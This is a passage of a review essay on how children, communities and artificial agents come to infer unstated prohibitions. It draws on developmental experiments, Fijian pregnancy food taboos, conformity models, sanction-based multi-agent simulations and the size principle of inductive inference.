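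Schmidt and Rakoczy's review describes no experiment in which children learned a ban only by seeing others avoid an act. A simple experiment could test this. A child would watch several adults cross a room to fetch something, each walking around a mat on the shortest route. A puppet would then walk straight across the mat, and the experimenter would see whether the child objected. Making the adults' detour longer for some children would show whether children consider how tempting the shortcut was. *Learning how to behave*, in which people picked up active behaviours faster than omissions, gives some reason to expect that children would find such a ban harder to learn than pushing a block.

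In an experiment by Li, Britvan and Tomasello, children aged three and a half helped to set up a pretend tea party. They watched someone on a video call reject three options, such as three kinds of snack, before choosing a fourth. The researchers measured whether the children took the fourth option, which leaves open whether they thought the other three were forbidden.

### Authority, aims and samples

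Perhaps children protest because a puppet has gone against an adult, rather than because it has broken a norm. In the 2011 experiment, children protested as much when the adult was a stranger who ignored them as when the adult addressed them by name. The adult therefore didn't need to exercise any authority over the child, but was still an adult in both cases. The tea party experiment was partly meant to address this problem. Half of the 104 children heard from a woman on the video call and half from a six-year-old girl. Both sometimes described their choice as a norm ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack") and sometimes as a preference ("For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack").

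The children gave up their first choice for the recommended item 28 per cent of the time when they heard a norm, and about 18 per cent when they heard a preference. The difference appeared with both speakers. On average, children followed the woman in 1.13 of four choices and the girl in 0.71, but the study was too small to show whether this gap was real. Li and colleagues also note that an adult host repeated what the speaker said, and that a six-year-old may have some authority over a three-year-old. Because the children were told what the group always does, the study is a better test of whether norms matter to them than of whether they can infer norms from conduct.

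Another finding is hard to explain as simple obedience. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe an experiment in which three-year-olds and puppets agreed on a rule for a new game. The children enforced the rule only if everyone had accepted it, and did not enforce it even when 90 per cent had agreed.

A child might also object because Max has failed to achieve the adult's aim. This is most plausible in one of the four tasks from 2011, where the adult put a wheel inside a bucket and closed the lid, while Max turned the bucket upside down and put the wheel on top. In the other three tasks, Max got much the same result as the adult by another method. Max also acted the same way whether or not the adult had seemed confident, but a child may think that a confident adult has a more definite aim, and that Max has therefore made a more definite mistake.

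Being in a laboratory may encourage children to see rules. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that children may copy carefully to show that they are paying attention, or because they assume that new toys come with instructions. Evans and colleagues (2018) note that in most experiments every demonstration includes the useless action, which may suggest to children that the experimenter expects it. When demonstrators differed, children aged four to six did not follow majorities that performed a useless action. But children in Lyons and colleagues' experiment kept copying after they thought the study was over, and Whiten and colleagues' participants didn't know there was a study.

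Much of this evidence comes from Western children. The children in the 2011 study attended German daycare centres, and three quarters of the families in the tea-party study were white Americans. Li and colleagues cite a study in which children in the United States and Melanesia copied more faithfully when an adult presented necklace-making as a convention rather than a practical task. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls across the cultures it compared. Both studies are about copying, so they don't show whether children everywhere would object to Max.

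Protest is an uneven measure. Children in the tea-party study protested only 6 per cent of the time when a puppet departed from the recommended choices, while those in the 2011 study protested in about 60 per cent of tasks after the confident adult. Schmidt and Rakoczy point out that a child who says nothing may be shy, may not care or may not have understood. That is reasonable, but it means silence is hardly ever evidence against the claim that children have inferred a norm.

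Some of the evidence from infants is weaker. Schmidt and Rakoczy report mixed results from attempts to repeat experiments in which babies preferred helpful characters to unhelpful ones. Even reliable results would not show that babies grasp norms, because a baby who looks longer at a surprising event may expect people to act differently without thinking they ought to. Schmidt and Rakoczy think solid evidence that children grasp norms begins at about age two or three.

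By the age of three, children have had a great deal of instruction and correction, so an experiment with three-year-olds cannot show whether they were born expecting rules or learned to from being told off. If they learned to, then a child can infer a norm about a snail shell from behaviour alone only because earlier sanctions taught the child to expect one. Heyes argues that children first learn about norms through the same general processes they use to learn any other pattern, and that properly normative thinking comes considerably later, with the help of language and an understanding of other minds. Schmidt and Rakoczy reply that children have a basic grasp of norms much earlier, but concede that most theories in the field are still too vague to test against one another.

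## The view that learners expect rules: evidence from cultural evolution

Three-year-olds who infer a rule about a damaged snail shell have made a mistake, but the same readiness to believe in rules could protect people from dangers they can't see. Suppose everyone in a village avoids a certain berry and nobody can explain why. A newcomer who wants proof that it's harmful has to eat some. A few mouthfuls will probably reveal nothing if the berry harms one person in fifty or does its damage twenty years later, and if it kills quickly, the newcomer finds out too late. A newcomer who avoids the berry without proof gives up only a little food.

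Researchers in cultural evolution study how practices spread and change as people copy one another. Many think useful customs often survive without anyone understanding them. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, give the example of Native American cooks who added lye, ash or lime to maize. This releases niacin, a vitamin that people who live mainly on untreated maize don't get enough of.

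### Fish that pregnant women avoid in Fiji

Henrich and Henrich studied food taboos in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish contain ciguatera toxins, which build up along the food chain and are usually most concentrated in large predators. Poisoning causes diarrhoea, joint pain and a burning feeling on the skin, and the worst of it lasts about a week. The toxins can also harm a foetus or reach a baby through breast milk. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58 per cent remembered at least one poisoning.

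The researchers asked women about 17 foods. At least 87 per cent reported a taboo on eating rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle during pregnancy. All five can be poisonous, and no harmless food came close to that figure. For breastfeeding, the share reporting a taboo fell to 52 per cent for shark and 30 per cent for turtle. Henrich and Henrich suggest that nursing mothers need more food and that these two are the least toxic of the five, though they admit they thought of this explanation afterwards.

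The taboos seem to work. In interviews covering 269 pregnancies, 75 women recalled when they had suffered fish poisoning. The rate was 7 per cent a year when they were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, 4.3 per cent during pregnancy and 2.7 per cent during breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that women may also have changed their habits in other ways. A woman would learn little by ignoring the taboos. If she ate as usual through nine months of pregnancy, her chance of poisoning at 7 per cent a year would be about one in twenty, so most women who tried this would see nothing wrong with the forbidden fish.

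The paper's supplement, *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for the evolution of Cultural adaptations*, reports that 77 per cent of women said they learned the taboos from their mothers, 61 per cent from their grandmothers and 37 per cent from their mothers-in-law. Only 4 per cent mentioned direct experience, and all of those women had also learned from other people. In two of the villages, nearly a quarter of the women also named "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. About two thirds of mothers could describe a case or two in which breaking a taboo had harmed a baby, but many told the same stories, and for most of the forbidden species the researchers found no cases.

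These women had accepted a ban with very little evidence of danger, but they may not have inferred it from what others did. A woman who learned a taboo "from her mother" might have heard an explanation or noticed what her mother ate. Most of the women also said villagers would be angry with anyone who broke a taboo, and would advise or scold her. The study is therefore better evidence that people accept unexplained prohibitions than that they discover unstated ones.

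A girl who only watched would still have had plenty of evidence. Villagers prize turtle and moray eel, and 97 per cent of the women reported craving fish. If a woman who normally enjoys moray eel refuses it for the nine months of pregnancy, dislike is an unlikely explanation. But many women find all fish disgusting in the first three months, so the girl would have to keep watching until the woman was eating other fish again but still refusing eel.

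Some women also reported taboos on safe foods. For example, 19 per cent said that pregnant women should not eat freshwater eel. Henrich and Henrich think that women who had received unclear advice extended the ban on moray eels to a similar animal. In support of this, the women who reported a taboo on freshwater eel agreed with the majority on 87 per cent of the other foods, compared with 93 per cent for the other women.

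### Why avoidance does not correct itself

A woman who wrongly believes that freshwater eel is dangerous won't eat it, so she never discovers her mistake. Suppose 1,000 people each eat a harmless shellfish once a month, and after each meal one in ten falls ill for some unrelated reason, blames the shellfish and never eats it again. After one month, 100 people have given it up, and after ten months about 650 have. They get no further evidence about the shellfish, and their children may never try it. By contrast, someone who wrongly thinks a poisonous shellfish is safe will keep eating it and probably find out.

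Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. They show that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky or unfamiliar ones. Slower learning and poorer memory reduce the bias, because learners give up less quickly or forget why they stopped. But both also make learners more likely to persist with an option that really is bad.

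The bias remains even if learners only cut back on something instead of avoiding it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. If the first two tries average +1, the ten further tries bring the estimate down to about 0.17 on average. If the first two average −1, the single further try brings it up only to about −0.67 on average. Over many learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59 per cent of learners end with an estimate below zero.

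A learner who uses Bayes' rule takes the number of tries into account, which removes the bias on average. But Denrell proves that in a standard case most such learners still underestimate the option, while a minority overestimate it by a larger amount. Someone who obeys an inherited taboo is worse off than any of these learners, because they never try the option.

People may also mistake coincidences for confirmation. In the Eastern Cape of South Africa, some women blamed children's ringworm and other health problems on fish, potatoes or peaches that the mothers ate while pregnant. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* notes that research has not established such a link.

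Learners might escape this trap by watching somebody who does not share their avoidance. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) tested this with cartoon bees. Participants gained one point for approaching a friendly bee and lost five for approaching a dangerous one. If they avoided a bee, they learned nothing about it. Bees were dangerous only if they had two particular features, such as spots and antennae. About half the participants settled on one of these features and avoided every bee that had it. They never got stung, but they missed a third of the friendly bees.

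None of the participants who continued alone in the second and third experiments discovered the correct rule. When participants could see the choices of a partner who followed the correct rule, but not the results, a third of them discovered it. When the researchers also told them the partner's rule, 80 per cent did. The partner's choices contained the evidence these learners needed, but most couldn't work out the rule from the choices alone. A learner in a village where everyone keeps the same taboo has no such partner to watch.

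A threat can keep people avoiding something even if nobody carries it out. Björn Lindström and Andreas Olsson told participants that choosing the wrong one of two pictures would bring an electric shock, although neither choice ever did. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015), participants who had watched someone else always choose picture A also chose it more than 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers promised a possible prize instead of threatening a shock, the figure was 60 per cent. In another experiment, each new group watched a member of the previous group choose. After five generations, participants still chose A 95 per cent of the time. Unlike a Fijian woman who craves fish, though, they gave up nothing by avoiding the other picture.

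Inherited beliefs can also survive even when people experiment. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues paid 200 people to make a wheel roll down a track faster by moving weights along its spokes. They gave 40 of them a misleading theory about where to put the weights. After five trials with accurate feedback, 30 per cent of this group still stated that theory. Nobody in the group without a theory came up with it. Both groups tried about the same number of different arrangements, but those with the misleading theory mostly tried ones that fitted it.

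### Copying the majority

An avoidance can also spread because people copy whatever most others do. In conformist transmission, learners adopt the majority's behaviour more often than its share of the population would predict. If 70 per cent of people avoid a fish, for instance, a newcomer has a more than 70 per cent chance of avoiding it too. *Conformity in mate choice* gives the standard formula, from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson:

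p = q + Dq(1 − q)(2q − 1).

Here q is the share of people who avoid the fish, p is the chance that a new learner will avoid it, and D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. The last bracket is positive if more than half of people avoid the fish and negative if fewer do.

Suppose 60 per cent of one generation avoid the fish and conformity is at full strength. The share in the next generation will be

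0.6 + 1 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.648.

This is the same as each learner looking at three people chosen at random and doing what at least two of them do. Repeating the calculation gives 72 per cent in the second generation, 80 per cent in the third and over 99 per cent in the sixth. If 40 per cent had avoided the fish at the start, the avoidance would have died out just as quickly. With no conformity, the share would stay at 60 per cent. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows that even weak conformity eventually makes the more common behaviour universal.

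The formula does not include whether the fish is dangerous or why people avoid it. A newcomer to the college who copied the majority would keep off the lawn, wet or dry, without necessarily believing that a rule forbade crossing it. Conformity can therefore produce compliance even when no one has inferred a prohibition. It may not explain lasting differences between cultures. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, predict that such differences depend on people reinforcing norms.

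### Whether people inherit a psychology for norms

If learners do expect rules, they could have inherited that expectation through their genes or developed it while growing up. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich argue that people have an evolved norm psychology. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environments to reflect local cooperative norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake describe this as a set of mental mechanisms and motivations for recognising, remembering, adopting and enforcing norms. Taboos like those in Fiji suggest why it might have evolved, since children who readily accepted their community's rules would have avoided dangers they couldn't have discovered safely.

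Heyes, by contrast, thinks children build this ability through general learning processes, conversation and other social interaction. Both sides agree that the content of norms, such as a taboo on eating moray eel, is cultural rather than innate. *Food taboos during pregnancy* supports this by reporting that the !Kung and Hadza of Africa have no food taboos in pregnancy.

If Chudek and Henrich are right, the ability to learn norms should appear early in every society, even where children receive little instruction, and children should learn norms differently from how they learn other things. If Heyes is right, this ability should depend more on the amount and kind of social experience children have, and mistakes in learning norms should resemble mistakes in other kinds of learning.

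The best-known cross-cultural evidence fits both accounts. Schroeder and colleagues describe a study by House and colleagues of children aged four to fifteen in six societies. Before deciding how much to share, the children watched a video of a local adult. In one version, the adult called the generous choice right and the selfish choice wrong. In another, the adult said both were fine. Children in all six societies were more generous after the first version, as an evolved norm psychology would predict. But this effect didn't appear until between the ages of six and eight, and it grew stronger after that, so the children could have learned to respond this way. The adult also stated the norm, so the children didn't have to infer it.

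Schroeder and colleagues' own experiment did require children to infer norms. Children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area saw a slideshow of an unfamiliar neighbourhood where people either behaved considerately or did things like drop litter. The children formed very different ideas of the local norms, including norms for behaviour the slides hadn't shown. Those who thought the norms were more cooperative gave more to an anonymous child from the neighbourhood, although the slides hadn't shown any giving. The experiment is good evidence that children generalise from conduct, but children of that age have already had years of rules and reprimands.

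Younger children provide a better test. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that around their first birthday, infants start to expect different people to use objects and words in the same way, but don't expect them to share tastes. We would expect this early distinction if people had an evolved readiness to learn conventions. However, infants could also have learned it from a year of watching people use spoons and name things.

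Some evidence favours general learning. Atkinson and colleagues gave children simple choices with information that came either from another person or from their own experience. Their abstract in the Cultural Evolution Society's *CES2018 abstracts* (2018) describes "source-independent biases", meaning that the children's biases did not depend on where the information came from. Stockholm University's *A new computational theory of social learning in animals* reports that simple learning by association, with some inborn tendencies, can account for most social learning in other animals. But choosing between two objects or following another animal to food doesn't require any idea that an act is wrong.

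A decisive test would need children who had seen plenty of ordinary behavior but had rarely seen or heard anyone correct a mistake. If they still treated something everyone around them avoided as forbidden, that would be strong evidence for an evolved norm psychology. Researchers could not ethically raise children this way, but societies differ in how much adults teach and scold, so they could check whether the age at which children begin to infer prohibitions varies with these differences.

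### What follows for artificial learners

If Heyes is right, a general-purpose artificial learner should be able to acquire the same ability, given enough of the right social experience. That experience would have to include conversation, correction and taking part in shared activities, because on her account these build normative thinking in children. A robot trained only on recorded journeys would lack most of that experience.

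If Chudek and Henrich are right, designers may need to build into AI systems some of what evolution gave people. Oldenburg and Tan did something like this when they built agents that assumed others were following shared rules. But a general learner could succeed without such help. It might learn from thousands of communities, far more than any child encounters, and come to expect rules because nearly all of those communities had them.

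If a machine learned norms this way, that would show that an inborn norm psychology isn't necessary for learning them, but children might still rely on one. A failure would count against Heyes only if the machine's social experience had been comparable to a child's.

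## The view that prohibitions are learned from sanctions

According to Heyes, children build normative thinking from social experience, including correction. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, give correction a larger role. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) describes social norms as a community's evaluations of which acts deserve approval and which deserve disapproval. Members expect one another to share these evaluations, and penalties, such as a refusal to trade, give them force.

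For the newcomer at the college, this makes other people's reactions better evidence of a rule than their conduct. Students who walk round the lawn may do so for different reasons, but a porter who shouts when a student crosses it is judging the crossing. Tan and Ong's participants likewise became surer of a rule when an onlooker objected to a violation.

### Why punishers need a shared list

Hadfield and Weingast use a model of one seller and two buyers to explain why the judgement has to be public. Suppose the seller gains 5 by cheating a buyer and loses 3 for each buyer who boycotts him for one period. Only a boycott by both buyers will deter him. The buyers have different ideas of what counts as cheating and can't confer. A buyer who boycotts alone gives up a purchase without deterring the seller, so each needs to know which acts the other will treat as cheating.

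A public classification of acts solves this problem. Each buyer must agree with it often enough to make boycotting worthwhile, but it doesn't have to match either buyer's views exactly.

Hadfield and Weingast are mainly explaining law, where an identifiable body, such as a court or the law speaker of medieval Iceland, announces the classification. No such body announces an unstated prohibition. The model shows why people would want a shared list of offences, but not how they would arrive at one if nobody announced it.

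### Expecting disapproval

On Bicchieri's account, a student keeps off the lawn as long as she believes that most people in the group that matters to her do so and that most of them think they ought to. She would start crossing it if she learned that everyone else did, or that nobody minded.

In some cases the first belief is enough. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on 3 September 1967, drivers mainly needed to know which side everyone else would use. Keeping off a lawn is different, because a student who is late gains by crossing even if everyone else walks round. Bicchieri thinks the expectation of disapproval is often enough to make people comply, even without formal penalties.

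These expectations can be wrong. Every student might think the others disapprove of crossing the lawn when none of them do. Bicchieri's conditions would hold, and everyone would keep off. A newcomer who tested the rule by crossing would meet no reaction and conclude that there was no rule. If other students saw this, they might stop expecting disapproval, and the rule could soon disappear.

### Arrows, feathers and silly rules

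Communities also enforce rules that have no obvious benefit. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with a dress code. People who follow a silly rule may still care about it a great deal.

Their example comes from ethnographers' work among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips but used only nine of the arrows. They shot most of their game with shotguns. A learner that assumed the men only wanted to hunt might ignore most of this work.

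One man makes his arrows 2.3 metres long, instead of the usual 1.4 to 1.7 metres, and uses brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the mockery better evidence of a rule than the fact that the practice seems pointless. But the man is the only one who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village, so people may mock his arrows because they already think him odd.

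Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules let people check whether their group still enforces its rules without losing much. They simulated groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, one agent is a potential victim, another is a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some agents are punishers and give up a small amount of payoff to show it. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers, and agents can leave if they doubt this.

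In the first test, 60 per cent were punishers, and agents started as confident of this as if they had met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules only made them worse off. In the second test, agents started as if they had met 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Their estimate was still 60 per cent, but meeting one non-punisher would cut it to 40 per cent (1.2 out of 3). In the first test, the same meeting would cut it only to 59 per cent (30 out of 51).

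Silly rules helped the less confident agents by letting them meet many bystanders before much was at stake. When signalling was only a small burden and nine in ten interactions involved a silly rule, about 75 per cent of groups lasted 250 rounds, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40 per cent of agents were punishers, and agents were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

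The agents in this model know every rule from the start, so they don't need to learn which acts are forbidden. Silly rules help them learn whether the group enforces its rules.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, studied agents that had to learn what to avoid. The agents gather berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, the berries it collects drop in value to 1 point each. By then it has eaten many others and can't easily tell which one caused the drop.

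Agents can also fire a punishing beam. The agent that fires it loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. An agent that eats a berry of a taboo colour becomes marked, and every agent except the marked one can see the mark. Anyone who hits a marked agent receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Some populations had no taboo, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some had that taboo and another on a harmless berry.

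Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, because punishment came much sooner after eating than the poison's effects. Once they had learned, they also earned more in total, even after losses from punishment were subtracted.

Adding the harmless berry to the taboos made learning faster still. At first, these agents ate more taboo berries and punished one another more. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with a single taboo, although twice as many colours were off limits. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that groups with the extra taboo earned more reward in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The difference in the sixth was no longer significant after they corrected for making ten comparisons. The benefit was temporary because the group kept giving up reward to enforce a useless rule.

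Köster and colleagues think the extra taboo gave agents more practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever it ate. Agents must learn to avoid each colour separately, though, and they learn this faster when others punish reliably. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. Among the 15 with both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could have been chance. Köster and colleagues also tested each agent in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Those trained with both taboos were quicker to punish and less inclined to eat the poisonous berry.

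In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the extra taboo tended to help more when there were more agents or berry colours, or when the poison took longer to act, though the pattern was uneven. Some populations with one taboo, but none with two, also relapsed into punishing agents that had broken no rule.

The experimenters chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. If hitting a marked agent had earned 15 points instead of 35, punishers would have lost a net 5 points each time and had no reason to do it. The agents also learned to comply from penalties they received themselves. A newcomer who learned this way would have to walk on the grass and be penalized before learning not to.

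### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the rules emerge from the agents' behaviour. Their agents share a record of every occasion when one agent could have hit another with a beam, including those when it didn't. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability p that the group would punish what it sees. Its error on each occasion is

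−ln p if the agent punished, or −ln(1 − p) if it did not.

If the network predicts a 90 per cent chance of punishment, its error is about 0.1 when punishment follows and 2.3 when it doesn't. The network therefore also learns from cases where nobody punishes the act, as the newcomer might when a porter watches someone lie on the gravel and says nothing. Agents earn a bonus for punishing acts that their classifier predicts the group will punish, and lose twice as much for punishing other acts.

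In one game, agents plant red, green or blue berries, which grow best when one colour dominates. Half the agents prefer to eat red berries and half prefer green. With the classifiers, agents learned what their group punished, and chance patterns in early punishments grew into rules about which colour to plant. Groups earned more than they did without classifiers. Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred.

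### Following a pattern without working out a rule

Researchers had to choose the rewards in all these simulations. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) object that small changes to reward values can dramatically alter a model's results. Joel Leibo, who also worked on the berry simulations, and his colleagues propose a theory without built-in rewards. In this theory, the brain contains something like a large language model that is trained on a culture and continues familiar patterns. People act, they propose, by answering questions such as "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?"

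Sanctions remain central. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), describes norms as patterns of behaviour that conventional patterns of approval and disapproval produce. A newcomer who hears the porter shout comes to see crossing the lawn as something people don't do there, and need not calculate how unpleasant another shout would be.

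Leibo and colleagues separate explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, which they may enforce consistently without being able to explain. If the rule about the lawn is implicit, asking the porter why he shouted may not help much.

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory needs fewer assumptions than reward-based theories to explain the same facts. But it makes a large assumption, that the mind has already been trained on a whole culture, and they accept that it explains less about how people first acquire a culture. This leaves open how much children depend on sanctions to learn their first prohibitions.

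### What a shout reveals about the rule and the porter

Köster and colleagues suggest that the beam could also represent a message, such as an eyebrow raised to show people that they have broken a norm. Anyone who interprets punishment as a message has to consider who sent it.

Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a rule against crossing the lawn and a 10 per cent chance that any given porter is bad-tempered. If there is a rule, every porter shouts at 60 per cent of the people he sees crossing. If there is no rule, a bad-tempered porter shouts at 50 per cent of them and an ordinary porter at 2 per cent. The table shows what the newcomer should believe after seeing porters shout at people on the grass.

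| What the newcomer sees | Chance of a rule | Chance that the first porter is bad-tempered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 10% |
| One shout | 32% | 53% |
| Two shouts from the same porter | 43% | 61% |
| One shout each from two porters | 80% | 22% |

A second shout from the same porter raises the chance of a rule to only 43 per cent, because a bad temper would explain both shouts. A shout from a different porter is much stronger evidence of a rule, and it also makes it less likely that the first porter is just bad-tempered. The newcomer gained the same advantage by assuming that all five walkers were following one rule.

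Watching punishment may also teach people how to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish some violations learn general rules of enforcement that they can apply to new violations. These rules vary between societies, so a newcomer who doesn't know whether a college's porters usually shout or only frown will find it hard to tell from a porter's reaction how seriously the college takes walking on its lawn.

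### When everyone keeps the rule

Sanctions occur only when someone violates a prohibition. A seller who knows that both buyers would boycott him never cheats, so there is never a boycott to observe. Punishment never occurs in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model either, because outsiders comply whenever the bystander is a punisher. In NormGym, Li and colleagues include at least one rule-breaker in every learning episode so that the newcomer has something to learn from.

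Vinitsky and colleagues ran into this problem during training. Once agents stopped doing something that the group punished, their classifiers received no more examples of it, so the researchers stopped training the classifiers after a fixed period. When they let training continue in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's reward rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that the classifiers could no longer correctly classify acts that had disappeared, which allowed those acts to return.

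In real communities, children and newcomers regularly break rules by mistake. Silly rules add more occasions for enforcement, but people who see a man mocked for his feathers don't learn from it whether they may walk on a lawn. Gossip can spread the news of a single violation, though people who learn from gossip are no longer learning only by watching. Vinitsky and colleagues compare their shared record to gossip. In the pollution game, agents that learned only from sanctions they observed themselves earned less than those with the full record.

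People may also show that they are ready to punish before anyone does anything wrong, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' punishers do. If a porter stands beside the lawn and stares at anyone who steps near the edge, a learner can get information about a sanction even if nobody crosses, provided it can tell what the porter is watching for.

### Sanctions that do not name the offence

Wynn and colleagues note that online communities often enforce their norms by removing or ignoring posts without explaining why. Suppose a newcomer suspects eight features of her posts, such as their length or the lack of a greeting, and one of them breaks a rule. Every ignored post has the offending feature, and each of the other seven has a 50% chance of appearing in any given one. On average, fewer than one of those seven will appear in all of the first three ignored posts, and about 0.1 will appear in all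 of the first six.

Silence therefore slows learning but doesn't have to prevent it. The method fails if two features always occur together. If all her long posts lack a greeting and all her short ones have one, she can't tell from ignored posts which feature the forum's members object to. To find out, she would have to write a long post with a greeting. People may also ignore a post because it is dull, so she can't be sure that their silence was a sanction.

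Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers learned to predict a wordless beam accurately, but all their agents already knew that a hit counted as disapproval. People often need more help to interpret a punishment. *Punish and Voice* (2013) compared versions of a game in which players could contribute to a common good and then punish one another, send messages, or do both. Punishment increased cooperation when players combined it with a message about the norm. However, such a message tells learners part of what they would otherwise have to infer.

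### Punishers with motives of their own

Some punishment isn't meant to enforce a rule. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents sometimes hit others to get them away from food. Heyes argues that much human enforcement may also be simple. People tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so they may be unfriendly to someone just for behaving unusually. If so, a newcomer who learns from frowns may only be learning which behavior is common, which she could have learned by watching what people do.

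Hadfield and Weingast could reply that a punisher's private motives don't matter as long as the community shares the classification. A porter may enjoy shouting and still be enforcing the college's rule. Self-interested punishment can even become a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that their classifiers began by learning patterns as simple as hitting an agent that might compete for a nearby berry. The agents then earned a bonus for punishing in line with those patterns.

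But a reliable penalty is not enough to make an act forbidden. If a gang robs everyone who takes a certain alley, people will learn to avoid it, yet nobody thinks walking there is wrong. Bicchieri's second condition distinguishes the alley from the lawn, because students who keep off the lawn believe that others think they should. The newcomer can look for evidence of this in how bystanders treat the punisher. Köster and colleagues suggest that the penalty for hitting an unmarked agent in their simulation could stand for the group's disapproval of unjustified punishment. If onlookers tell the porter to leave the student alone, his shout is much weaker evidence of a rule than if they nod.

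## When the absence of an act counts as evidence

When nearly everyone keeps a rule, a newcomer may wait weeks to see anyone punished for breaking it. Meanwhile, the newcomer sees examples of permitted conduct. Some people think watching others is enough to learn the rule, while others think the same behaviour fits too many possible rules. They disagree first about whether a record of what people do can show what is forbidden. The answer depends on how the examples got into the record.

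### The size principle

Suppose a college common room has an unwritten rule about what members may do there. One possible rule allows ten activities, such as reading and playing chess. Another allows those ten and ten more, including singing. The newcomer watches ten members, and each does something from the first ten. If members pick at random from whatever the rule allows, each example has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. Together, the ten examples favour the narrow rule by

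(1/10)¹⁰ ÷ (1/20)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

Psychologists call this the size principle. If examples are drawn from the acts a rule allows, each has a probability of one divided by the number of those acts, so every example favours the smallest rule that fits. A newcomer who first gave the narrow rule a 5 per cent chance would now give it 98 per cent, although nobody has mentioned singing.

This calculation treats all twenty activities as equally popular. If members who were free to choose would pick the extra ten only 1 per cent of the time, ten examples would favour the narrow rule by 1.1 to 1, and the newcomer would need about 690 examples to reach 1,024 to 1. As on the lawn, the absence of an act is weak evidence of a prohibition when few people would be tempted to do it.

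The size principle can also lead a learner to infer prohibitions that don't exist. Ten random picks from ten activities will usually cover only six or seven of them. If the newcomer saw six, a rule allowing only those six would make the examples about 165 times as likely as a rule allowing all ten. Scobee and Sastry's method had the same tendency to forbid everything unseen, and here only the learner's prior beliefs about rules counter that tendency.

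### How the examples were chosen

Suppose the newcomer writes many activities on slips of paper, draws ten from a hat and asks the steward whether each is allowed. All ten happen to be among the first ten activities, and the steward says yes every time. Both rules would have produced the same answers, and singing is missing only by chance, so the newcomer has learned nothing about whether it is allowed. Researchers call this weak sampling. In strong sampling, the examples are drawn only from activities the rule allows.

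Watching people is usually closer to strong sampling, because people who follow a rule choose among the acts it allows. But the observer's position can filter the evidence. If the newcomer's window overlooks only the gravel path, the newcomer will see people only on the path, whether or not walking on the lawn is forbidden.

In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) tested whether people allow for such filters. In one experiment, 225 adults saw rocks that a robot had collected on an imaginary planet. All the rocks were small and contained a substance called plaxium. Half the participants learned that the robot's claw could hold only small rocks. The others learned that the robot had used a camera to pick out rocks containing plaxium, so the lack of large rocks suggested that large rocks didn't contain it. After two rocks, the groups did not clearly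 differ. After six and after twelve, those told about the camera were much less willing to believe that large rocks contained plaxium.

Another experiment, with 789 people, varied how common large rocks were. If large rocks are rare, their absence should be weaker evidence, as with detours round wet grass. Participants thought large rocks more likely to contain plaxium when large rocks were rare, but the difference between the claw and the camera did not clearly shrink, contrary to the prediction. Three similar experiments gave much the same result. After a fourth main experiment, Hayes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that rarity affects how people use the filter.

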